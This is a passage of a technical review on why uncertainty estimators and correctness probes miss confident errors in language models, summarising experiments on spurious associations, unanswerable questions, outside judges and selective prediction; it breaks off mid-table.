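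Adding datasets to the training mixture helps most when one of them resembles the task at hand, but there is some evidence for broader benefits. Azizian and colleagues mention that Kadavath and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues reported decent results on a few held-out datasets after adjusting the language model itself and training on varied data. Both groups went beyond a simple probe on a fixed model, so the negative results above don't rule out that a model can learn a more general signal if training changes its hidden states. But good results on a few datasets are weaker evidence than a test that leaves out each dataset in turn.

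Dubanowska and colleagues recommend training an estimator on one dataset and evaluating it on another, comparing the result with a rule based on obvious features of the data, and checking that the estimator handles negation. The evaluation on a second dataset is the test to ask for before relying on an estimator outside its training data.

Without labels from the new task, the alternative is to be very cautious, which means rejecting many right answers. Azizian and colleagues used their probes to accept or reject answers on unseen tasks, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong ones. With an ordinary threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A conservative method designed for several tasks lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

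Collecting labels from the new task is usually the better choice, and few are needed. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on the task itself reached a useful AUROC with about 128 to 256 graded answers, and more added little.

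## Why do estimators miss errors made with confidence?

Many estimators use token probabilities, entropy or disagreement between samples as inputs. These help only if the language model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability, repeats across samples, or both. An estimator with only these inputs will score a confident error like a right answer.

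Suppose an estimator's only input is how many of ten samples agree with the model's answer. Suppose also that 1,000 graded answers fall into three groups (the numbers are invented):

| Samples that agree | Right | Wrong | Estimator's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 570 | 30 | 0.95 |
| Six to nine | 160 | 90 | 0.64 |
| Five or fewer | 30 | 120 | 0.20 |

The estimator is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.86, but it gives 30 wrong answers a 95% chance of being right. If a program shows only the 600 answers rated 0.95, 5% of them are wrong. A stricter threshold can't lower that rate, because all 600 have the same rating. Grading more answers would only confirm the 0.95 rating.

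The estimator needs an input that differs between the 30 confident errors and the 570 confident correct answers to separate them. Hidden states may provide such an input, and a correctness probe can separate right from wrong among some answers with a semantic entropy of zero. But only 30 of the 240 errors in this example are confident, so a probe trained on all 1,000 answers can do well mostly by learning to detect signs of doubt.

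### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Some confident errors come from false or misleading associations in the training text, and others from gaps in what the model learned. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set these aside and looked for confident errors on questions that the model can answer. Their method has three steps:

1. **Test the model's knowledge.** The model sees three solved examples and then answers the question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer only if all six attempts match the reference exactly.
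2. **Ask again with a different introduction.** One introduction imitates a child who wants help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model now answers wrongly, it has made an error despite knowing the answer.
3. **Measure how certain the model was.** The three measures are the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy.

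The threshold for "certain" is the value that leaves the fewest wrong answers above it and right answers below it, in a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors are rare in the natural mix, so using that mix would lower the threshold and count more errors as certain.

The spelling mistakes and the weak student make the second step look a little contrived. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, repeated the experiment with 56 prompts that were more natural, and people who rated a sample of them found them fairly neutral. Even an instruction to be truthful can cause an error. In the knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

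Another experiment checked whether the knowledge test measures knowledge. It took the mean shift in the model's internal states from wrong answers to right ones and added a multiple of that shift to the model's computation. This can bring out an answer the model has learned, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly six times, compared with 5% to 7% on questions it had failed six times. The difference supports the test, though most errors on the supposedly known questions remained.

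### How common are confident errors?

Between 10% and 40% of the errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* were above the certainty threshold, and *HACK* reports 9% to 43%. The figure depends heavily on the dataset and the measure. These are the averages for Mistral 7B in *HACK*, as a share of its errors on questions it knew:

| Measure of certainty | Base model, TriviaQA | Base model, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
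|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 18% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18% | 42% | 22% | 27% |
| Semantic entropy | 11% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

Instruction tuning also made high probabilities less informative. In one comparison, about 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. In the only pair tested for model size, certainty on errors was about the same for Gemma 2 27B as for Gemma 2 9B, or slightly higher.

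These percentages describe a fairly small group of answers. Out of 10,000 Natural Questions, the base Mistral model would pass the six-answer test of knowledge on about 3,110. At the published rates, it would get about 285 of those wrong with the natural prompts, and about 113 of the 285, or 3.6% of the 3,110, would be confident errors by first-token probability. But it would also get about 6,420 questions wrong on all six attempts, and neither study counted how many of those answers were confident, so the total number of confident errors could be much higher.

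"Certain" is also relative here, because it means above the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers. Any imperfect measure leaves some errors above that threshold. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA with the child's introduction, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5. The instruction-tuned model's errors with probabilities above 0.9 are better evidence of real confidence.

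Confident errors may be a distinct kind of error, or just the ones that happen to score high on a noisy measure. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under the child's introduction with those under the Alice and Bob story. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both. Random selections of the same number of errors overlapped by only 8%, so noise can't explain the result. But the model's least certain errors overlapped by 14%, which is also more than chance. For the base model on Natural Questions, the overlap was 35% for the most certain errors and 29% for the least certain. Much of the consistency may therefore come from questions producing similar levels of certainty, high or low, under both introductions.

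Some of the recorded errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Of the six examples printed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, at least two look right. Gemma gave "species richness", the standard term, as the measure of the number of different species in an area, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Its instruction-tuned version named Molly Parker as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 remake, while the reference answer, June Lockhart, played it in the 1960s series. Grading mistakes like these inflate the number of confident errors in particular, because a model is often confident when it is right. *HACK* reports a check of 40 answers that the grader had rejected, of which only one was essentially correct. This suggests such mistakes are uncommon, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate of 10% and wasn't limited to confident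 errors.

### Probes did better than measures of doubt

Simhi and colleagues first tested three methods, none of them probes, that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain. All three let through a substantial share of the errors, and the method that counts different answers among the samples performed worst.

*HACK* added probes to the comparison and measured the share of confident errors that each method prevents. A strict version of the score includes only errors that all three measures of certainty rate as certain. Averaged over six models on Natural Questions, the methods ranked as follows, from worst to best:

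1. Prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer or otherwise try to make it more truthful. The researchers could test these only on instruction-tuned models.
2. Methods based on disagreement between samples or on entropy.
3. A logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token at layer 15.
4. The same regression trained on extra copies of confident errors, which raised their share of the training data to 65%.

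The entropy methods ranked low partly because the researchers had selected the errors for low uncertainty. The ordinary probe, however, did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general, so it must have used something in the hidden states besides the uncertainty that appears in the model's output. The extra training examples brought a further gain of only 1 to 5 percentage points over existing methods.

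The probes' training and test questions came from the same dataset, which made the test easier. A probe trained with one group of prompts transferred to other prompts with a loss of less than five percentage points, but the prompts were all different introductions to the same kind of question.

### Four kinds of error

Confidence can mean that a model repeats its answer or that it assigns the answer a high probability, and an error can have one property without the other. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by these two properties into four types (drift, entrenched, confabulation and knotted) and predicts which scores can catch each type.

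The table applies the scheme to an invented case in which a model gives an obscure botanist's occupation in five samples. A "judge" is a language model that assesses the finished answer.

| Type | The five samples | Token probabilities | Scores that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | "He worked as a politician", then a painter, an actor, a lawyer and a priest | High on average | Agreement between samples, judge |
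| Entrenched | "Politician" every time | High | Independent judge only |
| Confabulation | Five different occupations, each in an unusual wording | Low | All three |
| Knotted | "Politician" every time, in five different wordings | Low | Token probabilities, judge |

Drift can occur when an answer has a high average token probability but changes each time the model is sampled, because the average can hide one uncertain word. If "politician" has a probability of 0.2 and the other five tokens in the sentence have 0.98 each, the average is 0.85. Knotted errors can arise in the opposite case, when the model is sure of the meaning but not the wording, so it repeats the same wrong claim in different words, each with a low probability.

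PopQA fills fixed templates such as "What is X's occupation?", and Chauhan suggests that a model that doesn't know an obscure person sometimes gives the template's most common answer, such as "politician". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to do this confidently, which makes the errors entrenched. Llama 3 8B gave similar answers with lower token probabilities, which makes its errors knotted.

Chauhan assigns answers to the four types using the agreement score and the probability-based score with the highest AUROC on each dataset, splitting each score at the value that best separates right from wrong answers. In seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the probability-based score was P(True), which measures how the model rates its finished answer. The labels "high" and "low" token probability therefore often reflect how highly the model rated its own answer.

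Part of the scheme is true by definition, so Chauhan also tests whether particular kinds of question produce the predicted types. Questions about popular people and things should lead to entrenched errors, and between 53% and 87% of the answers to them had high agreement and high probability. However, this count includes right answers, and models presumably know popular subjects well, so the result may mostly reflect confident right answers. Chauhan acknowledges that a test on wrong answers alone would be stricter.

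### A test on questions with no answer

The most striking result in *DECK* comes from 500 unanswerable questions in a dataset called SelfAware. Chauhan tested 15 scores on each model's answers and found that almost all of them were close to guessing or worse. The table gives the best AUROC for each kind of score:

| Kind of score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.587 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
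| Model's own probabilities | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.510 |
| Judge | 0.578 | 0.528 | 0.528 |

For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores were below 0.5, and P(True) fell to 0.331 from 0.675 on TriviaQA. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of scores based on a model's output. On this account, the model invents an answer and repeats it confidently, so neither agreement nor probability reveals the error. The judge doesn't know the answer either.

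The grading makes this conclusion doubtful. None of the questions has a right answer, so a response counts as correct if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer". Only 36 of Llama's 500 responses, 47 of GPT-4o's and 60 of Gemini's passed. "Nobody knows" and "experts disagree" aren't on the list, so some sensible responses probably count as fabrications.

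Even with a perfect list, AUROC would still measure only whether responses that admit ignorance get higher confidence scores than responses that don't. A good measure of doubt might well give the admissions lower scores, which would push AUROC below 0.5. P(True) may have done this for GPT-4o. It would be more useful for a developer to know whether invented answers to unanswerable questions score lower than correct answers to ordinary ones, but the test can't show this because it leaves out ordinary questions.

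It is also unclear whether the larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, repeated their invented answers. The agreement score used to sort their answers measured exact matches between samples, and it was zero for every answer, meaning that no two samples matched word for word. Because all the scores were tied, the threshold put every answer in the "high agreement" half. The finding that about 72% of these answers were of the entrenched type is therefore weak evidence that the models repeated themselves.

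Chauhan also trained linear probes on Llama's hidden states, using graded TriviaQA answers, and tested them on SelfAware:

| Layer (of 32) | AUROC on new TriviaQA answers | AUROC on SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The last layer did no better than guessing, whether or not the model was compressed. Layers 8 and 24 kept a weak signal. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was still reliably above 0.5, and the lower end of its margin of error was 0.51. The layer exactly in the middle had no signal.

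The change in labels could explain much of this drop. On TriviaQA, "I don't know" counts as wrong because it doesn't contain the reference answer, but on SelfAware it counts as right. A probe that had learned to treat hedging as a sign of error would rank the SelfAware responses backwards. Probes trained on SelfAware itself were no better than guessing at any layer, but they had only 18 correct responses to learn from. The test is therefore weak evidence that the last layer lacks information about unanswerable questions or that layer 8 has it.

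### How closely does uncertainty follow hallucination?

Confident errors are one reason uncertainty can be only weakly linked to hallucination, and the strength of that link varies a great deal. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) compared 46 estimators on three older open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The four tasks were answering from supplied documents (RAGTruth), giving short answers, writing long factual texts, and refusing questions about things that don't exist.

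No estimator was reliable on every task. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings of the estimators are, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the same model on different tasks, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13. For different models on the same task, it was about 0.7 for short answers and long texts, and about 0.3 for the other two tasks. An estimator's rank on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another.

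Response length sometimes predicts hallucinations better than uncertainty estimators do. For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, the number of tokens in the response had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty estimator, which was based on attention weights, and 0.63 for P(True). Long responses have more room for a mistake, and the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among responses of similar length, token count was hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. For Mistral, by contrast, the probability of the whole response and claim-conditioned probability still helped somewhat to detect hallucinations among responses of similar length.

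Three estimators learn what typical hidden states look like and treat unusual ones as a sign of uncertainty. Two of them were among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 model-task combinations, and the third was in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated responses need not be unusual, because the model produces them the same way as any other response. If so, an estimator that flags unusual hidden states would miss a fluent false answer for much the same reason that entropy misses a confident one.

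None of the 46 estimators learns from graded answers, so the study doesn't show how well a correctness probe would do.

### Could another model catch the errors?

An independent judge can catch an error even when the answering model shows no sign of uncertainty. For example, it can reject "Arctic fox" if it has learned that the answer is "polar bear". This should work best if different models make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions whose answers both had learned, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

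The benefit of an outside judge depends on which model is answering. On Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, Chauhan measured an AUROC of 0.844 with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, compared with 0.667 when Llama judged itself. But both outside judges are far more capable than Llama, so the improvement may not come from their independence. On GPT-4o's answers, the best judge scored 0.651, about the same as the 0.653 from measuring agreement between samples.

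Judges also miss errors that show obvious doubt. On Gemini's wrong answers to TriviaQA, the judge and the agreement score disagreed half the time, and about 80% of those disagreements were confabulations. The agreement score flags every confabulation by definition, so the judge must have missed them. They made up about 40% of Gemini's wrong answers, from a set of only 84. Chauhan's predictions allow a judge to catch all four types, but this one often missed confabulations.

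Using a judge alongside other scores therefore makes sense. On a held-out half of GPT-4o's PopQA answers, the best judge alone had an AUROC of 0.789, and a weighted average of three scores had 0.857. This adds at least one call to another model for every answer, plus several more samples if agreement is one of the scores.

### Refusing a question before scoring the answer

Chauhan recommends identifying unanswerable questions first and refusing them or looking them up, so that no invented answer has to be scored. This is sensible in principle, but *DECK* doesn't build or test such a filter. A head that predicts from the question whether the model can answer it correctly, like the one Kadavath and colleagues trained, could serve as this filter if its training data included unanswerable questions.

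A filter that refuses unanswerable questions also refuses some answerable ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and that the filter refuses 90% of them and 5% of the rest. It would refuse 45 unanswerable questions and about 48 answerable ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. It also would not detect confident errors on the answerable questions it lets through.

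### Training on confident errors

Probes trained on confident errors address the problem most directly. The main difficulty is finding enough examples. At the rate calculated above for Mistral, collecting 200 confident errors on questions it can answer correctly would take nearly 18,000 questions, each answered at least seven times.

A developer who only wants to detect errors can skip the knowledge test, because it doesn't matter whether the model could have answered correctly. The developer need only grade answers that the model gives with high probability or repeats in every sample. In the example at the start of this section, grading the 600 unanimous answers would find all 30 confident errors. These grades would also show how often the model is wrong when it seems sure, which is useful even if the probe fails.

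A probe trained on extra copies of confident errors needs recalibrating, because the copies can change the base rate. Evaluations should also report its results on confident errors separately, since a good overall AUROC can hide poor performance on them. The training examples should come from the model the probe will monitor. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe trained on a dataset not built for the model was worse at detecting that model's errors.

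## How do associations in the language model's own training data hide its errors?

A language model learns general associations as well as individual facts. Many people whose surnames end in "kov" come from Russia, so a model with no training data about a particular Ms Volkov may confidently name a Russian birthplace. Such spurious correlations affect the language model itself, unlike shortcuts in an estimator's training set, so they can distort the probabilities, samples and hidden states that the estimator uses as inputs.

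In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that such associations produce confident errors that current detectors can't find. They first tested this on invented people, for whom they could control the strength of the association.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

The synthetic dataset contains 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and employer's city. A probability ρ sets how strongly surnames predict an attribute. With probability ρ, a person gets the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise they get a random one.

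The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on text about 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts for each. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. To test detection, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of invented people, whose names they had made by changing middle names. A detector had to tell the two groups apart.

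Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities (an invented figure). At ρ = 0, a surname doesn't help predict the city, so a well-trained model's top answer for a nonexistent person has a probability of about 1%, compared with nearly 100% for a person it has memorised. At ρ = 0.9, the city assigned to the surname has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100, or about 90%, even if the person doesn't exist. The gap in confidence between memorised and nonexistent people shrinks from about 99 percentage points to about 10.

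Wang and colleagues tested perplexity, two versions of entropy, a score computed from attention weights, and a linear probe on hidden states. Some of these worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose, and most did badly at 0.9. The linear probe declined too, even though the researchers used the layer where it worked best.

They repeated the experiment with SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on a mixture of web text and the invented profiles, which another model had rewritten to sound more natural, and then fine-tuned it on questions. The detectors again did badly at high ρ, so the problem isn't confined to models trained only on artificial biographies.

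The wording of a question can have the same effect as a surname. When questions about a person's profession usually came in one fixed form, the AUROC of perplexity fell from about 1.0 to a much lower value as the link grew stronger.

However, because any answer about a nonexistent person counts as a hallucination, these tests required the detectors to distinguish familiar people from unfamiliar ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones. For a new person from the same population, the city associated with their surname would be right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9, so a confidence of 90% would be well calibrated. The experiment shows that the usual signals can no longer be used to tell whether an answer is a memory or a guess. The guess does harm when it is wrong, as it would be for the roughly 10% of new people whose birthplace doesn't match their surname.

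### Training the model to refuse

A developer could instead train the language model to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Wang and colleagues added examples of this reply to the fine-tuning data, then tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones with similar names.

As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Larger models had the same problem. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals rather than false answers. One would expect too few refusals for unknown people and too many for known people if the models could no longer distinguish the two groups.

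### Why a model that generalises is confident

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They represent questions as points on a sphere and answers as +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the answers are +1, in another 99% are −1, and everywhere else the answers are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely. A learner can infer the usual answer in the first two regions, but it has to memorise each answer elsewhere.

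The learner outputs a number *f*(*x*) for each question *x*. The sign is its answer and the size is its confidence. In the region where +1 is usual, the best prediction for a new question is the average answer, 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. The theorem concerns a learner that fits every training example exactly and still predicts new cases well. For a typical unseen question in either patterned region, its confidence satisfies

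|*f*(*x*)| ≥ 0.98 − *U*,

where *U* is an error term that shrinks as the training data grow. A detector that rejects answers with confidence below, say, 0.9 will therefore accept this answer, even though the learner never saw the question. A learner could avoid this by memorising its training examples and outputting zero for everything else. Detection would then be trivial, but the learner would be useless for new questions.

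This explains well why a learner can't both learn useful patterns and be unsure about every unseen case, but it doesn't show that detection is impossible. The learner's confidence is exactly 1 on its training examples, so with enough data a threshold of 0.99 would separate them from unseen cases at 0.98. If the pattern held for only 90% of cases, unseen questions would get about 0.8, which leaves more room for a threshold. The theorem also covers only confidence in the output, so a probe might find a difference in hidden states. Applying the theorem to language models relies on an approximation for extremely wide neural networks.

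Some evidence suggests that real models answer more readily when a relation follows a simple pattern. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests models with questions about synthetic subjects, for which they have no evidence. It compares 15 relations by their linearity, which is roughly how well a single transformation of the hidden states maps any subject to its answer. In four models, the more linear the relation, the more often the model invented an answer instead of refusing, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The paper acknowledges that this isn't direct evidence of the cause.

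### Using Wikipedia to measure associations

Nobody can set ρ in a model that is already trained, so Wang and colleagues needed a substitute for their tests on real models. They asked each model every SimpleQA question ten times and took its most common answer. They then looked up the people, places and other entities from the question and the answer in Wikipedia, and calculated how much their articles overlap:

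overlap = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either).

If 100 articles mention the question's entities, 50 mention the answer's and 30 mention both, the overlap is 30/120, or 0.25. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by overlap.

They tested four models, but could probe only GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. They accessed GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 through commercial services, so for these two they measured only each model's stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, and how often its ten answers agreed. Both measures rose with overlap. On the two models they could probe, every detector, including the linear probe, got steadily worse as overlap increased. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

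In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right one.

The decline in detection is consistent with the synthetic experiments, but overlap is only a proxy for a misleading association. The entities in a question and its answer also appear in the same articles when the fact linking them is well documented. The model should therefore be more confident in right answers as overlap rises, and the published confidence averages seem to include those answers. The five groups of questions may also differ in subject or in how well known their entities are, and either difference could affect a detector.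 Wang and colleagues don't report training a probe specifically on wrong answers with high overlap. A probe trained mostly on other errors might miss these even if the hidden states contained a usable signal.

### Do hidden states show truth or recall?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, trained probes on errors linked to associations. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

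Researchers divided a model's wrong answers to questions about people into two types by blocking its attention to the person's name and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error "associated". For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. They called the rest "unassociated", including guesses such as "Portland" for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned little or nothing.

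Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Associated errors made up about 29% of the errors about people in the top third of the popularity scale, but about 1% in the bottom third.

Each probe trained on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of the type it would be tested on. The table gives the AUROC for separating each type of error from right answers:

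| Input | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token (probe) | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Attention to the person's name (probe) | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer (unlearned) | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement between five samples (unlearned) | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

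The probes were good at finding unassociated errors but poor at finding associated ones, even after training on them. Cheang and colleagues trace this to how information moves through the model. When Llama gives a right answer or an associated error, a lot of information passes from the person's name to the last token, so the hidden states for different people diverge, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 by layer 25. For unassociated errors, less information arrives and the shared wording of the question has more influence, so the similarity stays at about 0.5. These errors form a cluster that a probe can recognise, whereas associated errors are mixed in with the right answers.

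They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, and only weakly whether the answer is true. Refusal training gave similar results. After Llama was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It was no more likely to refuse the latter than questions it had originally answered correctly, of which it refused 29.5%. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

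*Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) had reached the more optimistic conclusion that changes in hidden states contain rich information about truthfulness. But it compared hidden states for correct and hallucinated answers supplied to the model, and the results may not apply to answers the model generates itself.

The results from Cheang and colleagues are the best evidence here that some errors are inherently hard for probes to detect, but they don't show how hard. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but clearly better than guessing. The last-token probe also used only the last layer, which was not the best layer in the paired-example tests by Lee and colleagues.

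The division into types is also imperfect. Blocking attention shows that an answer depends on the person's name, but not that the training text links the two. For instance, a model that guesses a father's surname from his child's would depend heavily on the name without having learned anything about the family. And because the cut-off is the average for right answers, errors with a weaker association are classed as "unassociated".

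### When the model has learned the right answer

These results seem to conflict with *HACK*, in which an ordinary probe detected confident errors almost as well as other errors. The questions may explain the difference. The errors in *HACK* came from questions the model could answer, so its hidden states might have contained traces of the right answer. Cheang and colleagues did not limit their questions this way, and Llama may never have learned many of the parents' and spouses' names. Neither study tests this explanation.

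Other evidence suggests that a model can contain a fact and still get the answer wrong. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases where a model's internal scores rank the right answer above every wrong candidate, but the model is extremely unlikely to generate it, even in 1,000 attempts. On average, this happened for 7.2% of the questions. An estimator could in principle use such a ranking, but only if something else supplied the right answer as a candidate.

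*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses questions that require a choice between two scientists, along with separate questions about two underlying facts, one that rules out the wrong scientist and one that fits the right one. One version of Claude answered both factual questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These errors made up 61% of its wrong choices, whereas not knowing either fact accounted for at most 5.5%. Asking about the supporting facts separately might therefore expose some errors that the model makes confidently.

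Another option is to change the wording of the question and see how the answer changes. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses this idea to detect errors in which a keyword pulls the model towards a familiar but wrong answer. It links these errors to some things appearing more often than others in the pretraining text. The approach is less suited to arithmetic, where mistakes need not come from such associations.

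### Where stated confidence comes from

The confidence that a model states in words or numbers may also follow patterns in its training text. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace these statements to particular documents. They used OLMo models, whose developers have published the training data, and proceeded in four steps:

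1. Ask the model a question, then ask for the probability that its answer is right.
2. Retrieve ten training documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the model's reply.
3. Estimate each document's influence by comparing two gradients, one for the document and one for the whole exchange. A gradient shows how training on a text would change the model, so similar gradients suggest a stronger influence.
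4. Count how often a document about the content has more influence than a document about confidence, and divide by how often the reverse happens.

A ratio below 1 means documents about confidence usually have more influence than documents about content. The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that the largest model may be imitating expressions of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant content. The differences are smaller than they appear from the ratios, since documents about content had more influence in about 44%, 59% and 54% of the comparisons, respectively.

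For example, OLMo2-13B named John Anglin as the person who escaped from Alcatraz and stated a confidence of 0.8. The most influential pretraining document was about speech-recognition software that reports a "confidence between 0.0 and 1.0". But an even more influential document, from a later stage of training, mentioned a book called *Alcatraz Versus the Evil Librarians*. That document counted as relevant content because it shared a word with the question, which shows a weakness of the approach.

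A bigger problem is that leaving the stated confidence out of the calculation hardly changes the ratios (they become 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). This may mean that the method mostly measures influences on the rest of the exchange, though Xia and colleagues take it as a sign that the method is robust. They acknowledge that searching for shared words can miss relevant documents and that individual influence estimates are noisy.

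*Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, also describes a more direct test of stated confidence. It checks whether confidence changes more when an answer's meaning changes than when only its wording does, as a useful confidence score should. Stated confidence often failed, and so did a classifier trained to predict correctness from the question and answer. This suggests that both can respond too little to what an answer claims, although it doesn't show that training text is the cause.

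## Can an estimator be relied on where errors are costly?

Where errors are costly, developers usually choose a language model that makes few of them, so an estimator has to find a small number of wrong answers among many correct ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 200 are wrong. An estimator catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | All answers |
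|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Shown to the user | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged answers (14%) are wrong. The estimator is fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.85 as a yes-or-no rule, but correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so most flags are false alarms. Catching every wrong answer would raise the share of flagged answers that are wrong only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

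The estimator may still be worth using, because it lowers the error rate among the answers shown from 2% to 0.45%. If a person checks each flagged answer at a cost of $5, finding each error costs about $36. That is worth paying to catch a wrong drug dose, but not a wrong release date for a film.

Showing that few accepted answers are wrong requires grading many of them. If 1% of the accepted answers were wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A developer needs to grade about 300 accepted answers and find no errors to support an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If one answer is wrong, the required sample rises to 473. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 graded answers with no errors.

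A good estimator can easily fail this test. The one in the table is well within the 1% limit, but it has only about a 26% chance of producing no errors in 299 accepted answers.

### Entropy at strict error targets

Most published tests don't check whether an estimator can hold errors below a stated limit. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, did so for four open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They used the general knowledge questions of TriviaQA and two medical datasets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions based on research abstracts, and MedicalQA contains medical exam questions that the model must answer in its own words, without a list of options. For each model and dataset, they took four steps:

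1. Have the model answer 1,000 questions, and have a language model grade the answers.
2. Train the estimators on 700 of the answers.
3. For each target error rate, use another 150 answers to find the loosest threshold that keeps errors among the accepted answers within the target.
4. Apply that threshold to the last 150 answers, and compute the target calibration error (the gap between the actual and target error rates), averaged over targets from 5% to 30%.

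The study tested three scores based on the model's uncertainty: average token probability, semantic entropy over ten samples, and a semantic entropy probe. It also tested a correctness probe, a logistic regression trained on the hidden state just before the answer begins. A second logistic regression combined the correctness probe with one of the uncertainty scores.

The case for combining them is clearest for Qwen on TriviaQA. Many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The correctness probe gave these answers a wide range of scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. (The evidence for this is a scatter plot, without an AUROC for the zero-entropy answers alone, so it is hard to tell how well the probe separated them.)

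How the two methods compare depends on the model. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
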